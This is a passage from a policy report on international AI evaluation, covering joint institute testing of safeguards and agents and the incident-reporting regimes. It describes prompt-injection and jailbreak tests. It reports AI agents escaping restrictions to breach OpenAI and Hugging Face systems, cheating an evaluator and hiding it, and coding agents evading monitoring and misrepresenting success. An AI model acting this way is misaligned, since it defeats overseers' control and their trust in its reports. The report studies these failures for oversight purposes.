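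Partnership on AI, which has more than 150 partners across different sectors, describes the report as independent. Some of those partners are helping to pay for the project. The organization could support its claim to independence by publishing who funds the report and letting people outside the partnership do the scoring.

The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. The second Dialogue begins on 3 May, so delegates may have only a few weeks to look at it first.

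## Joint testing by government institutes

A government institute can run a model and record what it does, whereas the Global AI Progress Hub will collect organisations' accounts of themselves. When institutes from several countries test models together, they produce new measurements, which no other method in international use provides. These results need careful interpretation, because two competent institutes can give the same model quite different scores.

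### The network since its launch

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement (2024), the network described them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. According to the UK government, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name a year later and promised to concentrate on the science of measurement, and Britain became coordinator. The British and American institutes had already changed their names to the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, and AISI reports that their next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents.

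The network has published three joint exercises, the most recent apparently in July 2025. The United States helped run the first but is not named as a participant in the other two. The third exercise had two separate parts.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Runs | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | English, with one benchmark in 14 languages | Separate runs by institute | Software |
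| Multilingual, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language | 10 | One | People and one AI model |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, 2025 | One large closed model, one small open one | 156 per language | 9 | One | People and two AI models |
| Agents: hacking, 2025 | Two open models | 119 | English | Ten per task | Software |

### One model, three scores

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) all tested Meta's open model Llama on a set of school maths problems. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) reports that their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the difference to limits on answer length and to the software that extracted the final number from the model's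 working. If the limit cuts an answer short, or the software extracts the wrong number, a correct solution is marked as a mistake. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

The second benchmark tested reading comprehension and included questions with no answer in the text, to see whether the model would invent one. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The scores differed because the institutes prompted the model differently, not because any of them made an error. The American institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the others kept their instructions basic. If governments had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States but failed in Singapore and Britain.

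The institutes chose easy, familiar tests because they wanted to learn how to work together, so these scores provide almost no evidence about safety. They do show that a result is hard to use if its settings aren't reported.

### Safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) examines whether safeguards hold up outside English. Singapore led the exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and each graded the answers in one to three languages. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and some tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

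On average across languages, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The models' safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick them. In Japan's part of the exercise, such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

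Some of these differences came from the translation. A Malay version of one prompt turned "Hello" into "Helo", and the model refused to translate the word from English into Spanish because "Helo" isn't English. Another prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay text used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request sound innocent.

The law also varies by country. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that graded the Cantonese answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would be legal there.

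Graders also disagreed with each other. A model gave similar answers in French and English when asked how someone might disable copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the answer detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the model wrote, which they considered encouraging. This rules out inconsistent grading as the main cause, but mistranslated prompts also produce different answers, so the 80% does not measure differences in safeguards alone.

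The choice between a human and an automated grader mattered even more in some languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 of its prompts:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Number of these that the AI grader also caught | 41 | 11 |
| Share acceptable, according to people | 80% | 92.5% |
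| Share acceptable, according to the AI grader | 90% | 97% |

The AI grader never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so its rejections were useful. But it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's. The most common cause of disagreement across the exercise was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

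The human grades also had a weakness, because the graders could see which model had written each answer and what the AI grader had decided. In the next exercise, the institutes kept the automated verdicts separate.

### Agents that leak, steal and hack

The third exercise tested agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models simulated tools, such as email and file access, and three kinds of task. In the first kind, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In the second, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The third kind was harmless but easy to get wrong. For example, a user might ask an agent to post tweets from a file without noticing that one contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask first.

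The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Even the best results were below those of the worst category in the multilingual exercise. This is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, because the two exercises covered different models and subjects.

The pass rate mixes safety with competence, because an agent could fail a harmless task either by refusing it or by being unable to complete it. In English, agents were unable to complete about 30% of harmless tasks. France's institute recommended reading the results for the three kinds of task separately.

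A model can also look safer because it is less capable. Both models scored better in Farsi than in English when the user meant no harm, including when someone had hidden a malicious instruction in the material. Canada's institute found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and suspected that the agents were worse at following the attacker's instructions. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. If that is right, a government would be wrong to take reassurance from a good score in 2025.

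With only 156 tasks and one run per language, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way from chance alone, so a gap of a few points between two languages means very little. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient.

The hacking exercise, which Britain led, measured ability rather than safety. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran practice puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. The two models succeeded in 67.5% and 56.5% of attempts on an easier set of 79 puzzles, and in 10.5% and 8.2% on a harder set of 40. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than anything else the institutes varied.

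Ten attempts per task revealed how much luck a single run can involve. On roughly half of the easier puzzles, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five would probably have been enough. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process made almost no difference. Raising the setting that controls randomness cut one model's score on the easier puzzles by 39% and hardly affected the other. (Seah and colleagues' closing list of findings has these two models the wrong way round.)

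Some failures were the testers' fault. Problems with the test computers showed up in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. An evaluator who looked only at the final score would have attributed these failures to the model.

Two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, followed up the work on data leaks by jointly testing whether agents can complete common multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data when nobody is attacking them (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). They noted that agents had struggled to handle sensitive data in such conditions, perhaps because the agents did not recognise that the data was sensitive or consider who would see it (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

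### Agreed methods

By February 2026 the members had agreed on some principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, among them that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report uncertainty and consider different languages. The network's first joint guidance followed in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which carries the initials of the network's new name, separates two things that the pilot had mixed together:

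- **Scoring** should always be the same, with the same criteria and the same graders for every model.
- **Prompts and settings** may differ, depending on the purpose. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators should look for the prompt that suits it best. To find out how well one particular prompt works across models, they should keep it fixed.

Tuning a prompt can fit it too closely to the test questions, so the guidance recommends using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and calculating the published score only from questions not used for tuning. It also recommends that evaluators check AI graders' scores against human graders' scores and record which company supplied the model, because suppliers can run the same model in different ways that affect its performance.

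This advice is sensible and would have prevented much of the confusion in 2024, but it covers only automated tests, mostly of ability. The members left out tests of agents and of safeguards, the subjects of their own two largest exercises. They also left out how to interpret results, so an institute that follows every step will have a reliable number but no guidance on whether it is good enough.

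### What joint tests contribute

Developers could translate their tests into Kiswahili or Telugu, but a public institute with native speakers has more reason to. Native speakers noticed problems that would not have been visible from a score. For instance, when asked in Telugu about a Japanese man's family, a model gave an incoherent answer that described him as a film star.

Smaller institutes also gain experience. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks and helped analyse the hacking results. Singapore ran most of the multilingual and fraud tests on shared software and sent the others grading guides, so an institute could take part without a large computing budget of its own. For institutes with little money, France's institute suggests first identifying the decision a test will inform, and starting with a quick test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

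The exercises have been less useful for comparing models. The institutes were mainly studying testing methods, and they published the multilingual and agent results under labels such as "Model A", so a ministry could not use those results to choose between two products.

### Access, coverage and pass marks

The three exercises tested a few models, most of which anyone could download. None tested a leading model before its release, when a bad result could still change the developer's plans. Testing before release requires the developer's consent. In November 2024 the American and British institutes shared results from parallel tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They had run the tests before the model's release. The American institute now has agreements with five developers, the latest three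 from May 2026, Brookings reports.

A US executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. The order doesn't mention testing, and Brookings says it is unclear whether CAISI can use that access for its evaluations. Even if it can, the other nine members of the network would still need their own arrangements.

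The network covers 35 of the UN's 193 members, counting every EU member state. India is not among them, so Singapore's institute graded the Hindi answers and Canada's graded the Telugu ones. Neither the multilingual exercise nor the one on fraud and leaks covered Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. In Geneva, Paula Bogantes Zamora asked for evaluation to include regional variants of Spanish, Portuguese, and Indigenous and Creole languages, according to the United Nations transcript. With the network's current members, it isn't obvious who would grade answers in all these languages.

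There is also no agreed pass mark. An agent that passes 46% of tasks is almost certainly unsafe if it has access to bank accounts, but if it sorts holiday photographs, its safety depends on which tasks it failed. A single threshold would have to specify the tasks, the prompts, the grader and the use.

### Who should do the testing

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that today's evaluations fall short. There is much less agreement on who should carry out better ones.

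The case for government institutes is strongest when testing the most dangerous abilities. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons involves information that a state can keep secret and most private firms probably shouldn't hold. An institute's income also doesn't depend on pleasing the developer, though the institute does answer to a government. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the centre would use the network to advocate for "U.S. interests" as well as high scientific standards. Other countries may reasonably wonder what happens when the two conflict.

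Independent third parties could test far more systems. Brookings reports that participants at a closed dialogue on 23 July 2026 generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes. Several wanted assessment to be continuous, because models change after release. Others suggested that developers could show evaluators material they would not publish. In Geneva, Rebecca Finlay called for third-party evaluation. The institutes seem to expect third parties to do evaluations, since they wrote their 2026 guidance for them.

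The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, is more cautious. It accepts that outside assessment can bring valuable expertise "when implemented in appropriate contexts", but thinks the right arrangement depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous threshold and how much expertise the company has. These considerations are reasonable, but a developer that weighs them itself can decide that no outsider is necessary. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) makes secure access for independent third parties a research priority, particularly for models that can detect when they are being tested.

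Third parties would also need someone to check their competence. Medical laboratories check theirs partly by analysing identical samples and comparing results. The network's pilot was an informal version of this exercise and revealed a six-point error at a national institute. An accreditation body could give every applicant the same model and require them to explain any difference from a known score. This would test skill but not independence, so the body would also need rules on who pays.

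An international body would address a different complaint, which Bogantes made in Geneva, that countries and companies with the most computing power have more say over which benchmarks count, which languages evaluators cover and which institutions the world trusts to certify safety. She proposed only that countries move towards recognising one another's tests, not that they create a world testing agency. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, suggested linking national programmes that test AI under a regulator's supervision, so that countries could run trials across borders and share the evidence.

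The UN Panel can't fill the role, because its mandate is limited to existing research. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy began to organise an alternative, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. If it attracts countries outside the network, the world could end up with two sets of tests that are hard to compare.

For the next few years, dividing the work looks more realistic than relying on a single tester. Government institutes would handle weapons and other secret work, and accredited firms would do most of the rest. Both would use shared methods and test in a wider choice of languages. Participants in the July dialogue also wanted more data from real deployments, where systems encounter users and conditions that testers did not think to include.

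## Incidents as evidence

Incident records are one source of the deployment data that participants in the July dialogue wanted. They can reveal failures that testers didn't think to look for and that companies left out of their reports. One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, but measuring how often such failures happen, or whether they are becoming rarer, requires much better records.

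### What the OECD monitor counts

In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or other legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defined a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, a chatbot giving someone dangerous medical advice is a hazard, which becomes an incident if the person follows the advice and falls ill.

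The OECD's incident monitor uses software to scan news articles from around the world, pick out those about AI incidents and hazards, and group the ones that cover the same event. This is quick, and it works even for countries whose governments collect no incident data. But the monitor misses any incident that no journalist writes about. A faked video of a celebrity may produce hundreds of articles, while a system that wrongly refuses benefits in a rural district may produce none. The count can also rise because newspapers assign more reporters to AI. The AI Incident Database, a separate voluntary collection, accepts submissions from anyone, but these also rest largely on press reports.

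In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including when and where an incident happened, the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, the industry, and the AI system and its task. If regulators in Kenya and Japan both used the framework, a third country could combine their reports. Reporting is voluntary. In New Delhi, the OECD's head, Mathias Cormann, named transparency and incident reporting as the most important infrastructure to build now for frontier AI. Digital Watch reports that he thought the framework could become an international response centre.

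### The duty to report in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner if someone has died. The EU is deferring this and other obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so most of these reports are probably at least a year away.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining them a year later.

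Legal reporting duties should capture incidents that never reach the press, but the reports go to officials, and outsiders may not see them. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so it excludes near misses, which are more common, even though people can often learn the same lesson from them. A company that fears a penalty has a reason to classify an incident as minor. Digital Watch's account of the New Delhi session describes one compromise that would protect companies from legal and commercial penalties when they share near misses.

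### The UN Panel's first case

The UN Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, is about a single incident. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past their restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

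*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The word "reliably" makes the definition hard to apply. People eventually stopped these agents, but only after the restrictions had failed to constrain them. The Panel calls the case a warning about one route to loss of control and reserves "severe loss of control" for something worse. Without a rule for how often control must fail before it counts as unreliable, two databases could classify the same breach differently.

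Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system when three conditions coincide: the system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so. In his view, all three were present in this case.

Few people dispute the last two. The agents were evidently able to break in, and the Panel concludes that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. People disagree about the goal. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, points out that such test systems are meant to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and blames OpenAI's sloppiness. Tucker and colleagues similarly argue that the system did what its developers had built it to do. If agents have a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, harmful shortcuts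 are the logical result.

Carelessness explains the break-in well but other behaviour less well. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. An agent doesn't need to deceive its examiner to hack a server. The Panel's explanation is that when training rewards a score, a model may learn to earn the score without doing the intended task, or to interfere with the process that produces it. Tucker and colleagues could accept much of that and still hold the company responsible, since it chose the training.

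Tucker and colleagues have a stronger objection to the Panel's language. Some of the evidence about the agents' motives is text the agents wrote, which they warn reflects training data and context rather than intentions. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also describes agents as having "willingly" taken a risk for the benefit of their group. The criticism of that word is fair, but it matters less for safety. If agents tend to write about hiding something before they hide it, a monitor can use the text as a warning regardless of what produced it. One incident can't establish how reliable that warning is.

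### What a single case can establish

The Panel distinguishes incidents that have happened from what might follow. It does not estimate the likelihood or timing of severe loss of control, and it does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. The brief also acknowledges that experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible, which is an improvement on the preliminary report.

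The Panel is right that one failure is enough to refute a claim that safeguards always hold, and that stopping one group of agents doesn't prove that people could stop the next. But it goes too far when it states in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". By its own account, basic precautions were missing in this case, which makes the case poor evidence about how well safeguards work when they are in place. Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, thought that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

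Bengio would presumably reply that this was not the only such incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Government testers can have the same kind of accident as developers. AISI (2026), the British government's institute, reports that models took unsanctioned actions against real people during its own tests in July, without causing real-world harm.

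These cases make it harder to dismiss the OpenAI breach as a freak event, but they aren't entirely independent evidence. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by one partner, where a configuration mistake had given the models internet access after they had been told they had none, so the four appear to share a single cause. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, as is standard in such tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of what ordinary users experience.

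Tucker and colleagues also question why the Panel chose this case first and why it treated the breach as a problem specific to agents. A striking case can be useful for finding new kinds of failure, but the Panel would need a more representative set of incidents to study typical ones.

### How far the Panel relied on the companies

The brief draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. The Panel has no power to demand records, so it had to rely on what others had published.

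This is better evidence of the basic facts than a single company's report. Hugging Face was the victim and had little reason to protect OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, and that OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. METR provided another check. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio told the Council that independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. The evidence about causes is probably weaker, because it depends on how OpenAI trained the agents, and OpenAI holds most of the relevant records.

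The Panel could also study only incidents that someone had disclosed. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about another incident, involving a German-language wiki, many months before it became public. Even a company that wants to disclose every incident can miss some. Anthropic's first search found three of its four incidents. Staff came across transcripts of the fourth, from January, while gathering material for METR in August.

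The Panel names several gaps. No single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, even though failures can cross borders. Nobody knows whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. Assurance also has to cover the whole system around a model, which will require both new and adapted safeguards.

The Panel sees open questions in legal liability about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to pay. Tucker and colleagues think existing liability for corporate misconduct is enough reason to act. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods that governments could adopt from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

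### The proposals at the Security Council

Two days after the brief appeared, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

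All four expert and industry speakers wanted better incident reporting, but their proposals differed, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records:

- **Yoshua Bengio** asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism.
- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing threats with governments and infrastructure operators.
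- **Dario Amodei of Anthropic** proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.
- **Clément Delangue of Hugging Face** suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did.

Amodei's system would be useful as an alarm but nearly useless as a baseline, because it would record only the rare incidents serious enough to threaten global security. A baseline needs routine reports of small failures. These reports can arrive slowly as long as few are missing. Delangue's proposal would give investigators the most information, but agents' records may contain customers' private data or details that attackers could copy.

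Governments disagreed more. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, while the American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted international work to focus on sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*). These positions leave some room for a reporting system, since it need not involve a regulator.

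Three days later, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI planned for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The Chinese statement gave few details. A private channel could help prevent a crisis, but it would not produce figures that other countries could use.

### From counts to rates

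An incident rate needs an agreed unit. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another during the period the Panel examined, while Hugging Face's timeline lists some 17,600 actions over five days. A database could record the breach as one incident or as thousands. An incident rate also needs a scale of severity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* offers a scale for loss of control, from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms).

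The most important missing figure is total use. According to UN News (2026), more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that count doesn't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe from someone who leaves an agent running overnight with access to company servers. Airlines can compare the number of accidents with the number of flights. The equivalent for AI agents would be the number of tasks or hours of operation, broken down by how much access the agents had.

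An incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the company added transcripts from many other activities. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

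*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to a rate for ordinary work. Zhang's team at the research group Transluce studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found serious cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions (around 170). The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the percentages may not apply to other users.

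Even a good count of total use would not be enough if the share of incidents people report kept changing. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 150 |
| Share that someone reported | 20% | 40% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 2 | 2 |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |

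The number of reports tripled, which would look alarming, but the reported rate stayed the same and the actual rate halved. Even so, there were 50 more incidents in the second year than in the first.

Something similar may already be happening with real reports. In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and revealed six more incidents at the same time (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A rise in disclosed incidents after such a change could reflect greater openness, worse behaviour or both.

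Comparing two lists of incidents can help estimate how many are missing. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 30 appear in both. The second database contains half of the first one's entries. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. This works only if the lists are independent. Databases that both rely on newspapers tend to miss the same events, which makes the estimate too low. A better comparison would be between companies' legally required reports and an outside team's search of a random sample of agent records, but companies do not routinely give the access this would need.

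## What these processes have changed

Records that miss most incidents can't show whether AI is becoming safer, so they can't show whether an international process has helped. Some other effects are easier to see. It is useful to separate four levels:

- **Outputs:** what a process itself produces, such as reports, declarations and meetings.
- **Institutions:** bodies that go on working after a meeting ends.
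- **Law and conduct:** what governments require and what companies do.
- **Safety:** less harm from AI, or a lower chance of it.

Outputs are easy to count, but assessing the other levels requires estimating what would have happened without the process. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, initially defined influence as leading governments to policies and behaviour they would not otherwise have adopted. They later widened their search to include changes in who takes part in a debate, what those people believe and how they describe the problem, because effects on policy can be indirect and slow. The AI summits are only three years old, so some of their effects may not have appeared yet.

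The direct outputs of these processes are easy to attribute to them. Without resolution 79/325, there would have been no Co-Chairs' Summary, and the ministers who took part, more than 60 by CADE's count, would not have gone to Geneva. It is harder to say whether they would otherwise have spent those two days on something more useful.

### From Bletchley to testing institutes and a standing report

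The Bletchley summit has a good record of creating institutions, though the institute Britain announced there grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce it had set up earlier in 2023. Britain would very likely have kept testing models without the summit.

The spread of institutes to other countries is better evidence of an effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) listed institutes or similar bodies in the United States, Japan, the EU, Canada, France and Singapore as of March 2025. Large governments would probably have hired people to study AI anyway, but it is less likely that they would have built such similar bodies and run joint tests if leaders at Seoul had not said they wanted to link their institutes.

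The International AI Safety Report is the easiest result to trace to these processes, because the governments at the Bletchley summit asked for it. But the UN had already convened the advisory body that later recommended a scientific panel, so governments might have received an international synthesis without the summit. The UN Panel's first report came out in July 2026, 18 months after the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, so the summit may have given governments a synthesis that much sooner.

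There is much less evidence that the institutes have made models safer. Their joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could already download, so the results came too late to affect their release. Individual institutes have done more. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American institute had found security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed. This was a small but real improvement in safety, and it came from an arrangement between one government and one company.

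### From Seoul to company safety frameworks

Three of the twelve published frameworks came out before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to write them. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit. The summit can't have caused the first two, but DeepMind may have hurried to publish in time for it.

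The other nine came later, and their timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit. They might eventually have followed their rivals anyway, but it is unlikely that all three would have published in the same two weeks by chance.

The promise seems to have had less effect on quality. SaferAI gave its two highest scores to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had started writing their texts without the promise. They had also had longer to revise them, so the comparison is only suggestive. Eight of the 20 signatories have published nothing.

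The effect on conduct is more doubtful, because four leading signatories have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. They might have retreated further if they had made no public promise, but there is no way to test this.

The commitments may have mattered more because they gave lawmakers an existing practice to make mandatory. California now requires large developers to publish a framework. When the law passed in September 2025, several of the companies it covers already had one, which made the requirement easier for them to accept.

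### Effects on law and on safety

California's law is also the best example of an official text that draws on an international assessment. According to a July 2026 discussion that Brookings summarised without naming the speakers, the law's public reporting rules cover four categories of risk and draw on both the state's own frontier AI report and the International AI Safety Report. But the legislature had already passed a bill with incident reporting in 2024, before the first full edition of the international report, and the governor vetoed it. California would probably have legislated without the international report, which may have influenced the list of risks more than the decision to act.

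Participants in the same discussion said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and are prompting work there to track risks. China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, so the ideas could have reached China that way. But these are fairly obvious ways to divide the subject, and shared terms are weaker evidence of the report's influence than a citation would be.

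Neither example shows a government changing its mind because of a finding. There are also signs of indifference. The G7 launched its new questionnaire for the Hiroshima process in May 2026, but the texts its leaders adopted in June did not mention the process.

There seems to be no study comparing the harm AI causes with the harm it would have caused without these processes. Simply comparing harm over time would mislead, because AI could be more dangerous than it was in 2023, now that models can do much more, and still be safer than it would have been without the institutes. Researchers could look for smaller effects instead. For example, they could test whether attacks using the flaws that institutes reported to developers still work on models from companies that have no agreement with an institute.

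### From the UN Panel to the second Dialogue

The UN's reports and meetings follow each other closely, which can make it look as though each caused the next.

| Step | What happened | How far the earlier steps caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel to Geneva | The Panel presented its report on 6 July 2026 | Almost entirely, since resolution 79/325 requires it |
| Geneva to the Summary | The co-chairs named four areas of convergence | Entirely for the document, less for its content |
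| Geneva to the General Assembly | 128 of 194 speeches in September raised AI | Probably very little |
| Panel to the Security Council | Ministers discussed frontier AI on 23 September | Partly |
| Geneva to New York | The second Dialogue meets on 3 and 4 May 2027 | Hardly at all, since the Assembly had already decided to hold it |

Much of the safety content disappeared at the second step. António Guterres set four priorities in Geneva, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Of these, only capacity is prominent in the four areas that the UN Innovation Network reproduces from the Summary.

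Only five delegations had raised AI four years before the September speeches, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University. That was two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the increase surely reflects developments in the technology since then. Counting the speeches that used the Panel's findings would be a better test of the Panel's influence than counting those that mentioned AI.

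The link to the Security Council is stronger. Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council two days after the Panel published its analysis of the break-in at Hugging Face. But a ministerial meeting takes longer than two days to organise, and France, which convened this one, was also concerned that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. The analysis probably affected what ministers heard rather than whether they met.

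Three days later, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. In July, participants in the Brookings discussion had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on a specific issue, such as incidents involving open-weight models. The two governments then found such an issue, but outside the UN. The breach itself would explain their interest just as well as the Panel's account of it would.

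### What climate and ozone assessments achieved

Older assessments of global problems offer more evidence about what works. Clark and colleagues led a research programme that compared cases including climate change, acid rain and biodiversity. They concluded that influence came from the whole assessment process, and rarely from the written report itself. In that process, scientists, officials and others collect evidence, argue about it and learn from each other, both before and after publication.

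They also found that an assessment seemed to influence its potential users only if they saw it as salient, credible and legitimate. It is salient if it bears on a decision they face, credible if they trust the science, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and considered their concerns. Even all three together did not guarantee influence, and steps that improved one often damaged another. Audiences also judged the same assessment differently. Global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries.

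Timing also mattered. Acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe mainly because of changes in the region's politics rather than in the assessments themselves. Clark and colleagues present their conclusions as propositions for others to test, but this one suggests that a report governments ignore one year may still gain readers after a crisis.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for an AI panel. It has produced six main reports in 37 years, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes each as closely tied to high-level international policy. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of authors in climate modelling account for 30% of the output cited in intergovernmental policy documents. Many of these authors have links to the IPCC.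 AI governance had no comparable hub of scientists, although the small group that writes the international AI reports may be starting to form one.

#### The ozone panel

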